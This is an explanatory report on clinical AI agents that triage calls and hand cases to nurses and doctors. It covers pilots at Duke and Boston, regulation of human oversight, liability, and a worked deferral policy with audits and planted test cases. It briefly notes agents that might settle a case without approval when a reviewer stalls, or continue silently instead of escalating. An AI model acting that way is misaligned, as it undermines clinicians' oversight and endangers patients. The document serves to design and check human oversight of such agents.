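Duke's cancer nurses answer calls about side effects and symptoms, but many callers only want to change an appointment. Sage, a voice agent made by Ellipsis Health, collects information from each caller and filters out requests that aren't clinical. Hughes reports that in a pilot, Sage cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports a drop from 75% to 26%. Duke is now extending Sage to eight locations.

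The projected saving is 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs. That figure depends on how the forecast counts calls that no longer go directly to a nurse. Some of them may reach a nurse later, after the agent has taken down the details, and would still take up nursing time, though perhaps less of it.

Yesil's account has no figures for urgent calls, waiting times or missed symptoms, which matter more than the number of calls. As Yesil points out, a slight fever can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. A caller might mention it only in passing while asking to move an appointment.

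The share of calls going directly to nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot, which implies 490 fewer such calls per 1,000. The drop would be the same if all 490 callers wanted to discuss appointments or bills, or if ten of them had a fever that the agent overlooked. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require a record of what those callers said and what happened to them.

The agent could also make urgent calls safer. If nurses spend less time on appointments, a patient with a fever may reach a nurse in five minutes instead of 40. Duke could check this by comparing how long urgent callers waited for a nurse before and after it introduced the agent. The wait should be measured from the caller's first words, so that it includes the time the agent spends asking questions.

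### AMIE before urgent care visits

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Before the visit, the clinician received a transcript and a summary.

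A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient afterwards. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- The patient seemed in immediate danger of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

No conversation met these criteria, but supervisors stepped in with remarks three times. One asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected the date of an operation. The first two remarks concerned urgent information, which an agent most needs to get right.

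The absence of stops is encouraging, but it is little evidence that AMIE can recognize an emergency. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Even for patients like these, no stops in 100 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

Two other patients had to leave the study partway through because they turned out to have a problem that the study excluded. In both cases, the patient wanted to talk about something other than the reason for the visit listed in the chart. An agent that chooses its questions based on the stated reason for a call could easily miss the real one. System failures ended another five of the 114 conversations that patients started, so a clinic would need a way to notice such failures and call those patients back.

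The study also has unusually direct evidence on whether clinicians read an agent's handoff. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who attended their visits, and in 16 of those 60 (27%), the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Across all 98 visits, the share could be anywhere from 16%, if clinicians had read the handoff in every visit without a survey, to 55%, if they had read it in none of them. These clinicians had agreed to take part in a study and knew the patient was coming, so an unexpected deferral in a crowded inbox might go unread more often.

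Clinicians who used the summaries generally found them helpful. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%. This is another reason not to put an agent's best guess at the top of a handoff, because a hurried reader may stop there.

The study didn't test whether AMIE saves staff time, and it presumably took more of it, since one physician watched each patient. Halfway through, after 50 conversations, the researchers switched to a faster and somewhat less capable Google model because responses had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality.

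### Four agents compared

Cancer clinics have also adopted Remi, an AI assistant that talks with patients between visits and passes their symptoms to a team of oncology clinicians. Its maker, Reimagine Care, says this allows earlier treatment, and is extending the service to more sites at Moffitt Cancer Center. *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes Remi's use at a large Texas practice, including with patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy, a treatment made from modified immune cells. A patient with a fever needs to know how fast someone will answer, but the company's statement that its team gets information "in real time" only describes how fast a message arrives.

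| | Doctronic, Utah | Sage, Duke | AMIE, Boston | Remi, Moffitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Answer calls to cancer nurses | Interview patients before a visit | Track symptoms between visits |
| What triggers a handoff | Conflicting information, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Clinical need | End of every interview | Clinically relevant symptoms |
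| Recipient | Company physician | Triage nurse | Clinician at the visit | Oncology virtual care team |
| Response time | "Immediate" if urgent, with no time limit | Unclear | Visit within five days | Unclear |
| Share handed over | 28% | 26% of calls go directly to nurses | 100% | Unclear |
| Audit of cases not handed over | All in phases 1 and 2, then 5–10% a month | Unclear | None needed, since every case goes to a clinician | Unclear |

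The percentages in the table measure different things. Doctronic's agent declined to approve 28% of cases, but a physician also reviewed the other 72%. Duke's 26% is the share of calls that went to a nurse first, and some of the rest may have reached a nurse later. The similar figures therefore don't show that the agents are equally cautious.

Response time is the largest gap in the table, although it is one of the easiest things for the software to record.

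### What uncontrolled records can show

Records from agents in service are useful for finding the ways a system can fail. AMIE's five system failures and unread summaries are problems regardless of what a comparison group might have shown. Such records can also show how many cases an agent hands over, how long those cases wait and how often staff consider the handoff unnecessary. A clinic needs all of this to decide how many nurses to have on duty.

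These records are much weaker evidence that an agent improves care, because good outcomes may be due to which patients use it. The people in Utah who ask a chatbot for a refill may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients, a problem the state acknowledges in its own memorandum. In Boston, participants had to speak English and use a computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

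A smaller workload is especially poor evidence of safety, because the workload also shrinks when the agent misses cases it should hand over. In the example clinic, the less cautious setting cut the nurse's cases by more than a third, which would look like a success to a manager who saw only the nurse's queue, but it also doubled the number of missed cases.

Duke could get better evidence as it extends Sage to eight locations. If it randomized the order of the sites and started them a few weeks apart, it could compare sites that had the agent with sites that did not yet have it. The comparison would need to include how long urgent callers waited for a nurse and how many people went to an emergency department within a week of calling. With only eight sites, the results would still be uncertain, but they would be a much better measure of safety than the number of calls that nurses no longer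 answer.

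## Writing the rules for deferral: legal duties and a worked policy

Doctronic's agreement with Utah doesn't specify response times or backups. Four sets of legal or professional rules come closest to giving a clinic those details for its own policy, but none specifies who must answer an agent's message, how fast, or how many staff must be free to do it.

### What the rules ask of human oversight

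The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device in the United States. Software that advises clinicians can go unregulated if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely mainly on it. The FDA thinks urgent decisions fail this test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that estimates someone's general risk of future heart trouble may therefore be exempt, while one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a device.

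The FDA also states that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The experiment with a ten-second countdown supports this only weakly.

The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so an agent that advises patients directly, or renews a prescription with no clinician involved, doesn't qualify. The FDA can still choose not to enforce its rules, as it signaled in Utah's case.

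Lawmakers have postponed the date when Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act becomes binding to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Annex I includes medical devices, so the later date will apply to many clinical agents. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest goal given that flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of AI training.

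Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that a separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. A nurse who has all three may still have too little time for oversight if 40 messages are waiting.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. This voluntary and deliberately general guidance recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, train staff for their roles, report safety events, and check tools more often the closer they are to care decisions. In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). It covers organizations,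 not individual products, so a certificate doesn't show whether a particular agent's handoffs work.

CHAI has since addressed the subject more directly in its guide to agents, which it announced in July (CHAI, 2026). Under the guide, a voice agent must always escalate a clinical red flag, and this escalation is "exempt from optimization", so nobody may tune it down to save staff time. The guide also calls for a human to confirm an agent's output before it enters the patient's record. Taken literally, this advice rules out showing staff only the deferred cases, because every renewal changes the record. Staff at the 200-request clinic would again have to approve 200 requests a day, which invites automation bias. A clinic that lets its agent settle cases alone is departing from this advice and should write down why.

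CHAI offers less for measuring handoffs. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes the share of interactions that an agent transfers to staff, but sets no target for healthcare. In CHAI's map of its metrics, the column for how agents pass information to humans and other agents lists only gaps, with no metrics.

The fourth source is IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment. It ranks alarms by how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen. According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, "immediate" problems are likely to injure or kill within seconds to several minutes, and "prompt" ones only after several to many minutes. An amendment from IEC (2020) also distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from systems that only provide information. An agent that sends a message to an inbox is the second kind unless someone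 has engineered it to guarantee delivery, and even guaranteed delivery doesn't mean that anyone has acknowledged the alarm.

| | Status | Who must respond | How fast | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Nonbinding | A health professional, unnamed | No deadline | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | People the organization assigns | No deadline | Skills and authority, but no numbers |
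| Joint Commission and CHAI | Voluntary | Someone leads AI overall, but nobody in particular answers a handoff | No deadline | Nothing |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Equipment standard | The operator | Ranks urgency, but sets no deadline for a clinic | Nothing |

### Who answers for a failed deferral

The law on liability is unsettled, and who is liable may depend on how far the agent's message got. Suppose the woman who grabbed the counter collapses after taking her renewed lisinopril.

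If a nurse approved the renewal, the usual position, which Dinc and Ardic take, is that accountability stays with the licensed professional. This gives the patient an identifiable person to hold responsible, and the nurse did have the last chance to stop the drug. But a clinic that leaves 18 seconds for each approval may not have given the nurse a real chance. The clinic chose that pace, and the vendor may have sold it as a saving. The FDA's doubts about review under time pressure support the nurse's case.

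A nurse who opened the deferral and did nothing looks worse, since the log shows the warning arrived. But if two in three deferrals are unnecessary, the clinic has given its staff good reason to expect little from them, and it could have changed the settings.

If nobody saw the deferral, it is hard to blame the nurse. The clinic can accuse the vendor of failing to deliver the message, and the vendor can accuse the clinic of leaving the inbox unattended. Contracts may favor one side of that dispute in advance, as Doctronic's terms of service tried to do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the EU's Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between AI providers and the organizations that use their systems.

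A clinic could ask for a contract that uses the log to assign responsibility for each case. The vendor would be responsible until the message is delivered, the clinic until someone acknowledges it, and the clinician after that. The contract wouldn't bind a patient who sues all three, but the vendor, clinic and clinician would each know what to watch.

Voluntary guidance may also carry weight in court. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* discusses the Joint Commission and CHAI partnership under the heading "A New Standard of Care", though a judge might not treat the guidance as one. A clinic's own policy carries a similar risk, because a patient's lawyer can point to any deadline that staff missed. That is a reason to set deadlines staff can keep. Omitting deadlines would protect the clinic slightly but would not protect the patient.

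### A policy for the 200-request clinic

The clinic is open from 8 am to 6 pm. One nurse at a time handles deferrals, the shift changes at 1 pm, and a doctor is on duty throughout. The agent defers about 28 cases a day, and we assume four are urgent. The policy also assumes that the clinic has legal permission for software to renew prescriptions, which Doctronic needed a waiver to get.

Each clause has a label showing its basis. "Direct evidence" means researchers have studied the measure with clinical staff at work, even if the sender was a colleague or a simpler alert. "Inferred" means the support comes from a related problem. "Convention" means somebody has to pick a number or rule, and the clinic should test the choice. No clause has direct evidence from an agent's own deferrals.

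> **1. Red flags** (inferred; the list is a convention). If a caller reports chest pain, trouble breathing, fainting or nearly falling, signs of a stroke, heavy bleeding or thoughts of suicide, the agent stops the task and hands the case to a human, regardless of its confidence or the length of the queue. If the call drops while the agent is asking about one of these, the agent treats the answer as yes.

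The agent's confidence can't override this clause, because the chatbots in the psychiatric test were highly confident in all 23 emergencies they missed. The weak point is detection, since a plain word search running beside the language model would catch "chest pain" but not "had to grab the counter". The agent should therefore ask everyone on blood pressure tablets about dizziness and falls. The list of red flags should stay short, because each one takes nursing time from other patients.

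> **2. Recipient and backup** (inferred, except that direct evidence supports alerting two people). For every hour the agent runs, the schedule names one nurse to receive deferrals and one doctor as backup. If either name is missing, the agent takes messages but does not settle any case. The doctor is responsible for a case until the nurse acknowledges it. Emergencies go to both at once.

The direct evidence for alerting two people comes from the Stanford alert. How much a backup helps depends on whether both people are busy at the same time. If each independently misses one deadline in ten, both will miss the same deadline one time in a hundred. If the same busy Monday morning delays both, that rate could be close to one in ten. A backup at another site may therefore help more than one at the same site.

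> **3. The message** (direct evidence for the structure; the rest inferred). The message follows the I-PASS order, quotes the patient on important points, and lists anything not assessed on a separate line. The agent does not guess at answers it doesn't know. The message is at most 150 words long, with the transcript below it.

Most people can read 150 words in about 40 seconds, which leaves about 50 of a nurse's 90 seconds for thinking. The FDA recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and showing missing or unexpected data. Ordinary software, not the language model, should fill in the line that lists failed lookups.

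> **4. Deadlines** (convention; the three levels are inferred). The agent marks each deferral as emergency, urgent or routine. If a deadline passes, the agent moves the case to the next person. It never settles or closes a case because nobody answered.

| Level | Example | Effect on the nurse's work | Acknowledge within | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Chest pain during a refill call | Interrupts it | 2 minutes | The agent, which has already told the caller to phone emergency services, rings the front desk |
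| Urgent | Near-fall and a new water tablet | Rearranges it | 1 hour | The doctor gets the case, then the clinic manager 30 minutes later |
| Routine | Slightly old blood test | Fits into planned time | End of the next working day | The doctor gets the case the following morning |

The third column borrows from a draft IEC amendment described in *When is an Alarm not an Alarm*. In that draft, the three alarm priorities correspond to a caregiver interrupting current work, replanning it, or adding to later work. The deadlines can't come from the IEC standard, because a problem it classes as "prompt" may injure someone well before an hour has passed.

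According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, approval steps without a time limit or fallback leave agents stalled when reviewers are unavailable. If an agent stalls on a refill, the patient waiting for tablets can at least notice. It is worse if the agent stops waiting and decides without approval, because the nurse may assume the case is still open.

The agent also tells the patient what to expect, such as a call from a nurse by three o'clock, and what to do if they get worse before then. A patient who knows when the call is due can ring back if it doesn't come. In the last hour before closing, urgent cases go straight to the doctor, because after an hour's wait the staff would have gone home.

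> **5. Shift change** (inferred; the length is a convention). From 12:30 to 1:30 pm, the agent holds routine deferrals. Urgent ones go to the nurse on duty and also appear on the incoming nurse's list. The outgoing nurse talks through every unfinished case and stays responsible for each one until the incoming nurse acknowledges it. Each shift starts with a test deferral.

If deferrals arrive evenly through the day, holding routine messages delays only two or three of them. The conversation takes longer, but a case that one nurse has acknowledged but not finished is easy to lose because the software no longer counts it as waiting. The test deferral shows the incoming nurse that the agent can still reach someone.

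> **6. Daily limit** (convention). The nurse receives at most 30 nonurgent deferrals a day. After that, a second clinician takes deferrals for an hour. If that isn't enough, cases wait until the next day, but only if the patient has no symptoms and at least five days of medicine left. If the backlog remains, the agent stops accepting the type of request that causes the most unneeded deferrals and sends those callers to the front desk. The agent never meets the limit by handling cases it would otherwise defer.

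Thirty cases at five minutes each take two and a half hours, and urgent cases take additional time. The clinic averages 24 nonurgent deferrals a day. If the number varied only by chance, it would exceed 30 on about one day in 12, and would do so on three or more of ten working days only about 4% of the time. The clinic should therefore treat three or more such days in ten as a sign that it has too few staff or that the agent has changed.

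The last sentence of the clause goes against the mathematical models, in which an agent keeps more cases as the backlog grows. Those models assume that the agent knows how reliable it is, and tests give little reason to believe that language models do. Under the clause, some patients wait longer and the front desk gets busier, but both problems are easier to notice than a rise in missed deferrals.

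> **7. Stopping the agent** (inferred; a legal duty for high-risk systems in the EU once Article 14 applies). The nurse on duty can stop the agent without asking anyone. It then lists every open request, and new calls ring at the front desk.

Article 14 requires a way to halt the system "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state for a phone line. Here it means that callers never hear a dead line and half-finished renewals aren't lost. The clinic should also keep a list of all its agents so that this clause covers each of them. One health system in CHAI's announcement had built about three times as many agents in approved tools as it had formally reviewed.

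### Checking the cases nobody saw

The agent settles about 172 requests a day, one of which should have gone to a human. To check this error rate, a nurse who doesn't handle deferrals listens to 15 randomly chosen calls a day, or 300 in 20 working days.

Suppose the nurse finds no missed deferrals among the 300. If the true share of missed deferrals is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 0.99%, so the clinic can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in a clean audit gives approximately the same limit.

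A one percent limit allows up to 1.7 missed deferrals a day in a clinic where only about ten requests a day need a human.

| Missed deferrals found in 300 | 95% upper bound | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.4 |

An agent that missed exactly one case a day would still pass with a clean audit about 17% of the time. To show that it misses fewer than one every two days, the clinic would need to listen to about 1,030 cases without finding a miss, which would take 14 weeks.

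The arithmetic also depends on the auditor recognizing every missed deferral. If the auditor caught only a third of them, as the doctors did with errors in AI-drafted messages, a clean audit of 300 would be consistent with five missed cases a day. The auditor should therefore listen to the call and decide what should have happened before seeing what the agent did. The clinic can slip in a few recordings with known missed deferrals to measure how many the auditor catches.

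The clinic also needs to define a missed deferral in writing before the audit starts. Renewing a prescription for a patient no doctor has examined in two years may do no harm that day. But Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checkups. Some clinics would therefore want to count such a renewal as a missed deferral.

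At four minutes a call, the audit takes an hour a day, on top of the two hours and 20 minutes that the deferrals already take. A clinic that can't spare the hour could review fewer calls and accept a weaker guarantee. It could also draw more of the sample from calls about blood thinners and other risky drugs. Reviewers would then find more serious errors per hour, but the simple formula would no longer apply to the whole clinic.

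Auditing helps more the next morning than at the end of the month. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an agent's action and its discovery as the safety variable that matters. A nurse who finds the lisinopril call on Wednesday can phone the patient before she has taken many of the tablets.

### Checking the people and the messages

| Measure | What prompts a review | Basis |
|---|---|---|
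| Random audit | Any missed emergency, or five missed deferrals in 300 | Calculated; the trigger is a convention |
| Positive predictive value | Monthly figure outside 28–36% | Convention |
| Time to acknowledgment | Any late emergency, or more than one urgent case in ten late | Convention |
| Very fast approvals | More than one in ten under 20 seconds | Convention |
| Planted cases | A falling catch rate, or a backup who doesn't get the message | Inferred |

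If the agent still missed one deferral a day, the audit would find five or more in 300 only about 3% of the time. The trigger is slow, though, because if the agent missed three times as many, a month's audit would still find fewer than five about 40% of the time. The weekly list of patients who went to an emergency department after speaking to the agent should therefore be used alongside the audit.

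The clinic should watch for both rises and falls in positive predictive value. It starts at 32%, and monthly figures would usually vary between 28% and 36% by chance alone. A fall means more wasted work for the nurse. A rise could mean that the agent has improved or that it has become less cautious, and only the audit would show which. The clinic should also record why each deferral happened, as CHAI recommends, separating reviews that policy requires and sensible responses to uncertainty from rescues after the agent failed at a task it should have managed. Only the rescues count as the agent's failures, since a deferral that turns out to be unneeded may still have been reasonable when the agent sent it.

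Averages are a poor way to report acknowledgment times because they can hide long delays. If a nurse accepts 27 deferrals in ten minutes each and the twenty-eighth after eight hours, the average is about 27 minutes. The clinic should list every late case by name and file it as a safety event, even if the patient came to no harm. This fits the broad definitions of safety events collected in Duke-Margolis (2026), which include communication breakdowns as well as injuries.

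Approval speed matters wherever a nurse signs off on the agent's work, such as a renewal of a high-risk drug. *Beyond Automation Bias with a Human Signature*, from the software company OpenCoreEMR, proposes counting approvals that take less than a minimum time for the task and having a second clinician decide some cases without seeing the first decision. The second clinician is the better check, because nurses who learn about a 20-second minimum can leave the window open for 21 seconds. Speed figures should be pooled across the team, like the results of planted-error tests.

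Planted renewals with known errors test the nurses, but the clinic should also test the route between them and the agent. Once a month, without warning the backup, it can let a fake urgent deferral pass its deadline and check whether the doctor receives it. CHAI suggests choosing safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a colleague doing the same task, then accounting for mistakes a person almost certainly wouldn't make, such as continuing silently when it was time to escalate. For the lisinopril call, the clinic can test for this with a caller who mentions the near-fall halfway through a sentence about the pharmacy.

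Any change to the model, its instructions or the clinic's record system restarts these checks. Until the test calls pass again, a clinician reviews every renewal before it goes out, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot. Reviewing 172 renewals a day at a minute each takes nearly three hours, so the clinic should ask its vendor for advance notice of updates and avoid scheduling them for Mondays.
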